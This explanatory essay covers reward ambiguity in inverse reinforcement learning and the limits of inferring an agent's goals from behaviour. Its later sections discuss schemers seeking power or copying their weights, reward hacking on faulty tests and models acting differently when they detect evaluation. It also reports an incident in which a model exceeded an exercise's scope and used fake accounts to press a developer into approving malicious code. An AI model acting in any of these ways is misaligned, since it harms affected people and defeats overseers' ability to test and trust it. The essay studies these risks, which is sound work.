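Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy, or demonstrations of it, and searches for the reward that the policy serves, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy given a reward. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) wanted to let a machine learn a task by watching an expert, and to work out what a natural system is optimising. They began by describing the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy then earns the same amount and is therefore optimal.

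Excluding the zero reward does not leave a single answer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, had already found a way to rewrite any reward without changing which policies are best. Give each state s any number Φ(s) as its "potential", with zero for states that end the episode. Then change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

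This is potential shaping. The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it enters state s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves on the next step. Because the loss comes one step later, discounting reduces it to γΦ(s′), and the two cancel. Over a whole episode, only the starting state's potential remains, so every policy's return from that state falls by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same.

On the grid, suppose each cell's potential is the best return available from it: 0.729 in A, 0.81 in B and D, 0.9 in C, E and G, 1 in F and H, and 0 in I. With γ = 0.9, the rewards change like this:

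| Move | Old reward | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0 | 0 |
| F to I (goal) | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.154 | −0.154 |
| A into the wall | 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 ≈ −0.073 | −0.073 |

Under the old reward, an agent is rewarded only for reaching I. Under the new one, it gets nothing for reaching I and is penalised for every wasted move. The same sixteen policies are optimal under both rewards, and every policy's return from A is exactly 0.729 lower under the new one. An agent that pushes against the wall forever, for example, has a return of 0 under the old reward and −0.729 under the new one. No record of an optimal agent's actions on this grid could show whether it is maximising the old reward, which we might naturally describe as wanting to reach the goal, or the new one, which we might describe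 as wanting to avoid wasting time.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant are the only changes certain to be safe when the designer knows nothing about the environment. In a known environment, more rewards lead to the same optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data of various kinds. An optimal policy can show which actions are best in each state, but not how much worse the others are. A penalty of 1,000 for hitting the wall would lead to the same optimal policies as a penalty of 0.073.

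Surprisingly, an agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. A common model of imperfect choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which costlier mistakes are rarer:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta A_\star(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta A_\star(s,a')\big)}$$

Here A⋆(s, a) is zero for a best action and negative for any other, with a size equal to the return lost by taking that action. A higher β makes mistakes rarer. In cell A, moving into the upper wall loses 0.073 of return, so an agent with β = 10 goes right about twice as often as it moves into the wall. An observer who knows β can calculate the loss from those frequencies. Skalse and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average.

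### When the ambiguity does harm

Ambiguity about an agent's reward often does no harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a reward inferred from a Boltzmann-rational agent ranks all policies correctly, provided that the agent does choose that way and the observer uses the reward in the environment where the agent acted. An optimal agent's actions reveal less. If the agent sometimes takes each of its best actions, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies but may rank the others wrongly. If it always breaks ties the same way, as right-first does, even the optimal policies may be wrong.

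These guarantees disappear when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal odds. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of 1,000 for one and −998 for the other, so behaviour under these odds can't distinguish them. If the odds shift to 51 to 49, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages about 21. With large enough numbers, even a tiny shift in the odds would produce a large gap. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward can be as far from the true one as their measure of distance allows.

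A change in the discount rate can do the same. If cell B on the grid has a potential of 10 and every other cell has a potential of zero, entering B adds 9 to the reward, leaving it subtracts 10, and pushing against the wall there subtracts 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the best policies are the same as before. With γ = 0.5, an agent starting in A does best to enter B and push against the wall forever, for a discounted return of 8, compared with about 4.1 for passing through B on the way to the goal. If an observer inferred this reward from an agent with γ = 0.9 and gave it to one with γ = 0.5, the second agent might never reach the goal.

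These are worst cases. A learning algorithm that favours simple rewards would probably not pick 1,000 and −998 over 1 and 1, and the proofs give no estimate of how often real algorithms go wrong. But they show that the behaviour is consistent with such rewards, so any confidence about a new environment has to rest on something other than that behaviour.

### Bad reasoning or a different goal?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes a known link between what an agent wants and what it does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann were thinking of people, who make systematic mistakes, but their argument applies to any agent whose competence is unknown. They describe an agent using a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into policies and contains all of the agent's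 skill and errors. The observer knows the policy π completely and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

Any reward is compatible with the policy π, because for every reward there is some planner that turns it into π. The four pairs of planner and reward below all produce the right-first policy on the grid.

| Planner | Reward | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a best policy, going right when moves tie | 1 for reaching I | Seeks I and plans well |
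| Finds a worst policy, going right when moves tie | −1 for reaching I | Dislikes I and plans as badly as possible |
| Follows right-first whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move that right-first makes | Wants each move for its own sake |

Simplicity can favour the agent that seeks I and plans well by only a small margin. Most people would choose that agent, and they would probably appeal to Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Any program that produces a planner and a reward can produce the policy in one more step, by applying the planner to the reward. From the policy, a few more lines of code produce the agent that wants nothing or the agent that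 wants each move for its own sake. Those descriptions are therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest one that exists. The agent that dislikes I and plans badly is about as simple as the one that seeks I and plans well, since the two differ only by a pair of minus signs.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code, but choosing that language would assume the answer in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

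They also argue that, for people, the sensible description is much longer than the absurd ones, so Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. A full account of a person's biases would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number sways what that person will pay for chocolate and how much it sways what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it's less convincing for simple artificial agents. On the grid, "plan well and reach I" is a very short description, so the sensible and absurd descriptions are close to tied on simplicity, which is still enough to block the inference.

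Watching the agent in more environments does not show which reward and planner it has, because a record that covers many environments is just a longer policy, and every reward still fits it with some planner. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, points out that two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable for the purpose of predicting. The difference between them matters when somebody changes the planner or the reward separately. If engineers improved an agent's planning and left its reward alone, an agent that seeks I would still go there, while an agent that dislikes I and used to plan badly would now stay away. The difference also matters for a machine that helps people by maximising the reward it infers from their behaviour, which would do great harm if it inferred the reverse of what they want.

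Armstrong and Mindermann propose solving this problem by adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions cannot come from observation. People routinely judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

A fairly weak assumption about how an agent chooses may be enough to infer what it wants from its actions. Skalse and Abate found that algorithms that assume Boltzmann rationality can infer a reward with the right optimal policies even when that assumption is wrong, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This condition excludes an agent that plans as badly as possible, but it also excludes anyone who habitually chooses the worse option, as people do when a bias is strong. An algorithm that assumes perfect choice tolerates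 no error in that assumption.

### The same goal with different beliefs

An observer who knows an agent's goal, and knows that it reasons perfectly, may still be unable to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this with a medical example in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They treat an agent as if it had an internal model of causes and effects and always took the action that the model rates highest. They count any probability that follows from the model as a belief. They claim only that some such model matches the agent's behaviour, and make no claim about how a network works inside. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment.

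In the example, an AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and its utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. The patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. Patients come in five equally common types, and the observer cannot see a patient's type. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI would choose for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1.

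Two internal models, M1 and M2, fit everything that happens in training. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the outcome under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training, M1 | Outcomes in training, M2 | Pressure fixed at 1, M1 | Pressure fixed at 1, M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
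| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The training outcomes are identical in every row, so no amount of training data can distinguish the models. In both, the average utility is 0.6 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 0, so an agent with either model chooses treatment 1.

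When blood pressure is fixed at 1, the two models lead to different choices. An agent with M1 expects 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, so it stays with treatment 1. An agent with M2 expects 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0, so it switches to treatment 0. In both settings, the models give the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. Their predictions differ only for types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was 0 throughout training. The models can differ there because training never showed what happens to those patients at a blood pressure of 1.

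The two agents share the goal of making patients well but differ in what they believe will achieve it. If M1 is true, the agent with M2 gives the worse treatment and its patients average 0.2 instead of 0.8, although nothing is wrong with its goal. An observer who saw only the switch might conclude that the agent had a bad goal all along.

### When an observer can rule out an action

In the medical example the training data exclude neither treatment, but sometimes they do exclude one. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can prove that there is at least one action it won't take. Their theorem covers environments in which some variable Z has a fixed value z, like the blood pressure of patients on the second drug. If the agent has no other information to go on when it chooses, and utility lies between 0 and 1, the observer can rule out action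 d* exactly when some other action d satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y \mid z]\,P_d(z)\;-\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_{d^*}}[Y \mid z]\,P_{d^*}(z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)\Big) \;>\; 0$$

Here P_d(z) is the share of training cases under action d in which Z already had the value z, and E[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The formula compares the worst case for d with the best case for d*. The observer can learn from training what happens when Z equals z, but for all other cases must allow that the agent expects utility 0 from d and utility 1 from d*. If the worst case for d is still better than the best case for d*, then d has higher expected utility than d* in every model that fits the training data.

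In the example, 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, so its worst case is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. Treatment 0 worked for half of them, so its best case is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.8. The difference is −0.4, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. The reverse comparison gives −0.8, so treatment 1 is also possible.

Conditions that were common in training help the observer because they leave fewer cases to guess about. If the success rates stay the same and p is the share of patients with a blood pressure of 1, the difference between treatment 1's worst case and treatment 0's best case becomes 1.5p − 1, which is positive once p exceeds two thirds. If 80% of the training patients had a blood pressure of 1, the observer could be sure that the agent would not choose treatment 0 for patients on the second drug.

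The observer also needs to know what has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that the causes of blood pressure are different in a new hospital, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any treatment, whatever the training data were. Data about the new patients make the agent somewhat more predictable. If the agent knows that 90% of them have a blood pressure of 1, then treatment 1's worst-case advantage for those patients rises from −1, the lowest possible value, to about −0.55, which is still too low to exclude treatment 0.

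### When the goal is unknown too

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's utility. But an agent that earns a high reward may be pursuing a proxy for that reward that worked well in training. Suppose the medical AI maximises its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health. For patients on the second drug, treatment 1's worst-case advantage then drops from −0.4 to −0.64. Without any assumption linking the two notions, it drops to −1, so the observer has learned nothing about which treatment the agent prefers.

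An observer can therefore infer something about an agent's goal from high scores only by assuming how that goal relates to the reward. The assumption may be reasonable, since an agent whose goal had little to do with the reward would usually score badly. But the scores do not establish how closely the two are related in conditions that training left out, and the observer can narrow down the agent's later behaviour only as far as the assumption allows.

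Even an observer who knows an agent's utility cannot infer all of its beliefs from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues consider a definition of fairness in which a decision is fair to someone if the result would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Suppose patients in one group have an average outcome of 0.7. The agent may believe that these patients would have averaged anything from 0 to 1 in the other group, so the difference it perceives could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the average, this range includes zero and is one unit wide. Behaviour alone can therefore never prove that the agent regards its decisions as unfair, since the difference could be zero, or that it regards them as nearly fair, since the difference could also be large.

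The theorem is about fairness in the agent's own model. People can still measure whether the agent's decisions treat groups differently, which would be more useful to most regulators. The theorem matters more to someone who wants to hold an AI responsible for what it intended.

### How much can more observation settle?

Observers can use more than one environment. In the medical example, a single trial of the second drug would show whether the agent has M1 or M2, because an agent with M1 would choose treatment 1 and an agent with M2 would choose treatment 0. More generally, Bellot and colleagues prove that the limits on behaviour tighten when the agent is grounded in several environments. Suppose a new environment fixes both blood pressure and diet. The original training and a trial that fixed only diet each give a worst case and a best case for each action in the new environment. For each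 action, the observer can keep the higher worst case and the lower best case.

Observing an agent in more environments also narrows the set of rewards that fit its policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each source distinguishes some rewards that the other does not. Within one environment, though, most sources leave similar ambiguities. Adding people's comparisons between behaviours to demonstrations may therefore reduce the ambiguity less than watching the same agent after the walls have moved.

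Tests can separate M1 from M2 because the two models lead to different actions in some situations, but they can't separate the agent that seeks I and plans well from the agent that dislikes I and plans as badly as possible, because those two always act the same. A test also helps only if someone thinks to run it. The second drug is an easy case because the observer already knows which variable will change. Some agents may also behave differently when they detect a test, which the next section discusses.

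Safety may not require knowing an agent's goal, or even predicting exactly what it will do. A hospital that needs to be sure its AI will never give a dangerous dose doesn't need to know which safe dose the AI will choose. Weak predictability, which here means being able to rule out the dangerous doses, is enough, and it is much easier to establish than exactly what the agent will do.

The guarantee is weakest where people would most want it, because rare conditions widen the gap between worst case and best case, and the most dangerous actions are often ones whose effects people have rarely seen. The theorem also requires a record of the agent trying every action at least occasionally, which a designer may have good reasons to prevent. It also assumes perfect knowledge of the training environment. When Bellot and colleagues let the agent's beliefs about training differ from the facts by a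 total of 0.1 in probability, the worst case for treatment 1's advantage fell from −0.4 to −0.55.

### Is there one correct description of a goal?

All these arguments treat an agent's goal as definite, even if an observer may fail to discover it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can objectively measure whether an agent is pursuing a goal. In their view, such a measurement only shows how well a formal model fits the agent, and whoever builds the model decides what counts as a goal.

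They mainly criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which an agent is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal. The standard illustration is a mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not go for cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. Every goal has more detailed versions, and the definition gives no general way to decide between them. In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. Random wandering is then indistinguishable from determined pursuit, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the modeller sets up the problem.

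Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside the agent has similar problems. Xu and Rivera, for example, trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from models' internal activity, using models trained on sparse rewards as the goal-directed examples. Such a classifier still has to distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of the same goal, and it depends on which examples the researchers choose.

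Potential shaping gives this view some support. "Reach the goal" and "waste no moves" lead to the same optimal policies on the grid, and would still do so if the walls moved, as long as the discount rate stayed the same. If nothing inside the agent matches one description better than the other, there may be no further fact about which goal it has.

Experiments can answer many of the questions about the mouse, however. An experimenter can swap the cheese for a different piece, or offer cheese that the mouse can't eat until the next day. M1 and M2 also differ in their behaviour, not just in how we describe them, since one would change the treatment and the other would not. Rajcic and Søgaard's example from AI safety is a language model that might try to block administrators' access to its server. People may never agree on whether to call that a goal, but whether the model would do it, given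 the means, is a question about its behaviour.

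## Could an aligned and a misaligned agent earn the same reward?

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend and misaligned if it pursues something else. Both kinds of system can earn the same reward, because training rewards behaviour and different motives can produce the same behaviour. A shop assistant may be honest at the till because they think stealing is wrong, because the manager is watching, or because they want to be trusted with the keys to the safe so they can steal from it. The manager will see the same behaviour in each case until the assistant has the keys.

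A misaligned system could earn full reward, but that does not mean training is likely to produce one. Researchers disagree mainly about how likely this is.

### How training selects motives

The behavioural selection model is a way to predict which motives training will leave in a system. It treats the system as a collection of patterns of computation, each making some actions more likely in some situations. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded actions more likely by strengthening the patterns that favoured them. A pattern therefore gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads to its own strengthening.

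If researchers could switch off a single pattern, they could measure its influence as the KL divergence between the system's action probabilities with and without it.

In this model, a motive is a pattern of favouring whichever actions the system predicts will bring about a certain result. Calling a system a "reward-seeker" is a prediction about its choices and doesn't assume that some part of the network represents a desire for reward.

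A system that learns to write programs might be rewarded for the number of automatic tests its program passes, plus a score from a second network that predicts how people would rate the program. If a few of the tests are faulty and accept only wrong answers, the system can earn the highest possible reward only by passing those tests too and writing whatever the second network scores highly, even where that differs from good work.

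Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motive that could all produce this behaviour. The table adds the motive that the developers intended.

| Motive | Why the system earns reward in training | What to expect after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | It aims at reward itself, or at keeping its influence through training | Probably acts much as if training were continuing |
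| Scheming | Keeping its influence helps it reach a long-term goal | Looks for safe chances to gain power |
| Patchwork of proxies | Separate drives, such as passing tests and pleasing raters, add up to high reward | Depends on the drives |
| Intended motive | Good work usually earns reward, except where the reward is faulty | Does what the developers want |

The best-known fitness-seeker is the reward-seeker, which aims at high reward for its own sake. Nobody is sure what it would do after release, when there may be no reward to earn. It might well act as though it were still in training, or developers might keep training it on real work, so that there would still be reward to earn. Redwood Research expects a reward-seeker monitoring a copy of itself to report misconduct, because reporting would earn it reward. A schemer in the same job would have a reason to keep quiet. The reward-seeker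 would keep reporting only as long as developers could recognise the misconduct once they saw it.

Another fitness-seeker, the influence-seeker, aims to keep its influence over the system's behaviour and will give up reward to do so. Developers might distinguish it from a reward-seeker with what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the system control over its own reward inside a sealed-off environment. A reward-seeker that believed them would set its reward to the maximum. An influence-seeker would decline, because developers who saw it take the reward would probably retrain it. A schemer would probably decline for the same reason, and an aligned system would decline because nobody wants it to cheat, so a system that passes the test by declining could be any of these three.

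Some fitness-seekers would behave identically throughout ordinary training. For example, one agent might seek the total reward of the episode, and another only the return that follows its current action. Language model developers usually give a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, both quantities then equal that reward at every step, so the two agents make the same choices. Redwood Research suggests that an agent that cares only about its current action may be less likely to seize power, since that would take many coordinated actions, but gives this argument little weight.

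A schemer has a goal that it is more likely to achieve if it survives training. The stock example is a system that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. It earns high reward because developers would retrain a low-scoring system, and the retrained system might no longer care about paperclips. After release, a schemer would probably seek power whatever its goal, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. This is why scheming is the family that worries researchers most. A schemer might still earn slightly less than the maximum reward if it took risks during training, such as trying to copy its weights to an outside computer.

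Patchworks are the hardest to predict. Some would behave after release much as they did in training, while others would include a drive that does harm once circumstances change. A drive can also be limited to certain kinds of task. One model trained at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in chat. A patchwork does badly when training keeps adding new kinds of task, because drives tuned to the old tasks miss rewards that a reward-seeker would pursue directly. If the developers use only a handful of reward functions, one drive for each may be enough to earn high reward.

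### When the reward is faulty

If the tests and ratings measured exactly what the developers wanted, an aligned system would also earn the highest possible reward. Where they don't, it earns less than systems that exploit the fault. Suppose every system can solve every task and earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, but one task in 50 has a test that rejects correct solutions. An aligned system that still submits correct solutions averages 0.98, while misaligned systems that submit whatever the test accepts average 1.

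Training may not be precise enough for that gap to matter. In the mazes with the mouse and the cheese, training could produce an agent with the wrong goal if that agent lost no more reward than training tolerated, and the same can be true of an agent with the right goal. Training can stop at the aligned system if it accepts any policy within 0.03 of the best possible average reward, but not if the tolerance is 0.01. More thorough training would therefore make the aligned system a more likely result when the reward is right and a less likely one when the reward is faulty.

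The aligned system also survives if it never discovers the cheat during training. If a system never tries to exploit a fault in the reward, it is never rewarded for doing so, and no update can strengthen the motive to cheat. Many current language models probably finish training without discovering some of the cheats that would have earned them more reward.

Developers can also close the gap by changing the instructions instead of the tests. If they say that anything that passes the tests is allowed, a system that follows instructions can satisfy a faulty test without disobeying, and so earn full reward. This is called inoculation prompting.

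The best evidence that training on the same outputs can produce models that behave differently comes from experiments described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). Researchers trained a language model on insecure programs written in reply to simple coding requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, though its training involved neither. When the researchers kept the same programs but changed the requests to ask for insecure code, the model did not become broadly misaligned. The paper compares this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

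Both models had learned to write the same programs, so nobody could have predicted the difference by inspecting the programs alone. The models learned from fixed examples instead of from reward, so the experiment is only an analogue of two agents with equal reward. Still, it shows that training on identical behaviour can lead to good or bad conduct elsewhere, depending on what the behaviour meant in context. A model given permission still produces the bad code, but the permission changes what else it learns from doing so.

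### Tests that a misaligned agent can pass

Developers normally test a system before releasing it. If the system behaved the same way whether or not it was being tested, a wide enough range of tests might separate the motives in the table. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks what tests can establish when a system's behaviour may depend on signs of being tested.

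Let θ be a hypothesis about the system that fixes how it would behave in every possible interaction. It could be a reward function, a set of preferences or a list of rules. The hypothesis gives a policy π_θ(a | h, z), the probability of action a after interaction history h, when the system also has information z. This z is anything correlated with being tested, such as phrasing that is more common in safety tests than in ordinary use. The theorem makes three assumptions:

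- The evaluator observes the system in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible hypotheses include some under which behaviour depends on z.
- Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, lead to the same behaviour throughout the test and to different behaviour somewhere outside it.

No test of this kind can then distinguish θ from θ′ on behavioural evidence alone. The proof writes out the probability that the test produces a particular exchange of t messages and t replies. Let q_i be the probability that the evaluator sends the i-th message, given the exchange so far, and p_i(θ, z) the probability that the system then gives the i-th reply. The sum runs over the signs z that can occur in the test, each weighted by its probability:

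$$\Pr(\text{exchange}) = \sum_{z} \Pr(z)\; q_1\,p_1(\theta,z)\; q_2\,p_2(\theta,z) \cdots q_t\,p_t(\theta,z)$$

The choice between θ and θ′ can affect the test's records only through the system's replies, and each reply has the same probability under both for every history and every sign that occurs in the test. Each possible record therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and so does any score that an evaluator calculates from the records. This remains true however many times the test is repeated, so repetition would not help the evaluator tell the hypotheses apart.

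The theorem depends mostly on its third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Someone who doubts that training ever produces a system like θ′ can still accept the theorem, which Santos-Grueiro presents as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. The dependence on z adds to the familiar point that tests are finite, because it lets a system act differently in the same situation depending on whether the sign is present. Developers could otherwise find the situations they had left out and add them to the test, but this doesn't help if every test carries the sign.

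This can happen without deception. A network that relies on an accidental feature of its tests will also behave differently when that feature is missing, and during the tests it looks the same as a deceptive one.

Santos-Grueiro specified two agents for a simulated grid, where they had to reach a goal without falling into lava. Blue guard rails always lined the grid's bridge in the test, but were there only half the time in deployment. One agent always took the safe path, and the other took a risky shortcut when the rails were missing. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro also showed with a small language model that a system can pass every test that is openly marked as an evaluation and follow a different policy when the marking is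 absent.

How far behaviour can change depends on how much the system can find out. Let R stand for the setting, test or deployment, with each equally likely. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much the system's observations Z reveal about which setting it is in. Santos-Grueiro shows that

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

Here V is the largest difference, between test and deployment, in the probability of any action or group of actions. Suppose the best available clue lets a system guess its setting correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With natural logarithms, that clue carries about 0.005 units of information, and the formula limits the change in behaviour to about 10 percentage points. The guard rails on the grid carry about 0.22 units, which allows a difference of up to 66 points, and the actual failure rates differed by 48 points.

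Evaluators can limit the problem by making tests hard to tell from real use, which is easiest for everyday tasks. A system can observe a real opportunity to escape human control, and evaluators would struggle to stage a convincing copy. A limit of 10 points is also little reassurance if the action is disastrous.

None of this makes a passed test worthless, because the theorem covers only hypotheses that match throughout the test, and many misaligned systems would fail. Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth:

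$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

Suppose that before a test, an evaluator puts the odds that a system is aligned at 9 to 1 and expects every aligned system to pass. If one misaligned system in ten would also pass, a pass raises the odds to 90 to 1. If all of them would, the odds stay at 9 to 1. In both cases, a pass doesn't change the odds between an aligned system and a schemer skilled enough to pass. Those odds depend entirely on how likely training was to produce such a schemer.

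### Which motives are likely?

We can't predict much from the number of motives that would earn full reward unless we also know which ones networks learn easily. One argument that scheming is likely relies on that number. A huge number of long-term goals would lead a system to earn reward as a means to something else, whereas few goals amount to seeking reward for its own sake, so training would nearly always produce a schemer if it selected at random among the motives that earn full reward. But training doesn't select at random. In the white-line mazes, for example, the reward would have allowed every agent to turn out like Agent-439, yet the other 511 did not.

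Simplicity is a better argument. A single goal that applies everywhere may take less of the network to represent than a long list of drives, and training strengthens it on every task. This favours scheming over a patchwork of drives, but it favours fitness-seeking too.

A schemer needs some machinery that a fitness-seeker does not, to work out that reward serves its goal and to notice when it no longer does. If earning reward is always the best strategy in training, this machinery never changes what the system does there. Redwood Research suggests that it might therefore gradually disappear, or never form, leaving a system that simply seeks reward. This is a reason to expect less long-term deception, but the resulting system would still be misaligned. Pressure for speed may even favour a patchwork of habits, since following a habit takes less computation than planning.

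Testing can shift these odds in either direction. If developers discard every system that accepts the offer in an honest test, they remove reward-seekers and keep influence-seekers and schemers, along with any aligned systems. Training against the warning signs is riskier, because it may only teach a reward-seeker to disbelieve the offer. Redwood Research thinks that developers could avoid this fairly easily if they were not in a race, but that a company whose systems keep failing may be tempted to train until the warning signs disappear. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly complains that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies publish.

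The persona selection model gives more reason for optimism because, on this view, language models already have a stock of motives when reinforcement learning begins. According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns during pretraining to simulate the many characters who appear in its text, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer. If so, the insecure-code result is unsurprising, because someone who adds security holes to a program unasked is probably not an ethical and competent assistant, while someone who adds them on request may be.

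Marks and colleagues cite work in which researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that strongly controlled this kind of broad misalignment. The model behaved worse when the pattern was strengthened and better when it was suppressed. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have drawn on a type of character that the model had already learned.

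If this is right, post-training is unlikely to produce a goal that no human or fictional character would have, and can easily produce a decent, helpful character. It can also easily produce malicious characters, because human writing is full of them. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged that goal. It more likely came from the many stories about AIs that want paperclips.

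The persona view may also describe future systems less well than present ones. Networks with no pretraining have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour that isn't based on human characters. More post-training gives a language model more room to develop such behaviour. Marks and colleagues didn't find the persona view less useful in 2025, when post-training grew considerably, but they are unsure how long that will last.

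One experiment that is hard to classify gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and had the model continue the user's text. In one case, heads led to a task the model tends to prefer and tails to one it strongly dislikes. The model put the chance of heads at 88% and of tails at 1%, while the version before post-training typically put both near 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected text in which the Assistant was not speaking, which would be unexpected if post-training had changed only a character.

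The selection model and the persona view both largely leave out reflection. A capable system might think about its own aims and revise them, and many copies of it might share conclusions through a shared memory. Its motives could then change after release without any reward. Culture has shaped human motives in this way, in addition to natural selection. Reflection could lead a badly trained system to better aims or a well-trained one to worse aims, so leaving it out makes both kinds of prediction less reliable. The selection model would also predict poorly if motives depended heavily on accidents early in training.

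A person can therefore think that today's systems are mostly aligned and still expect problems. For example, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

### How evaluators weigh good behaviour

A 2026 incident shows how hard it is to interpret improved behaviour. In an exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used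 fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

The test succeeded in exposing serious misconduct. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Both explanations fit the results, so repeating the same test could not show which is right, and evaluators would have to vary how obvious it is that the model is being tested.

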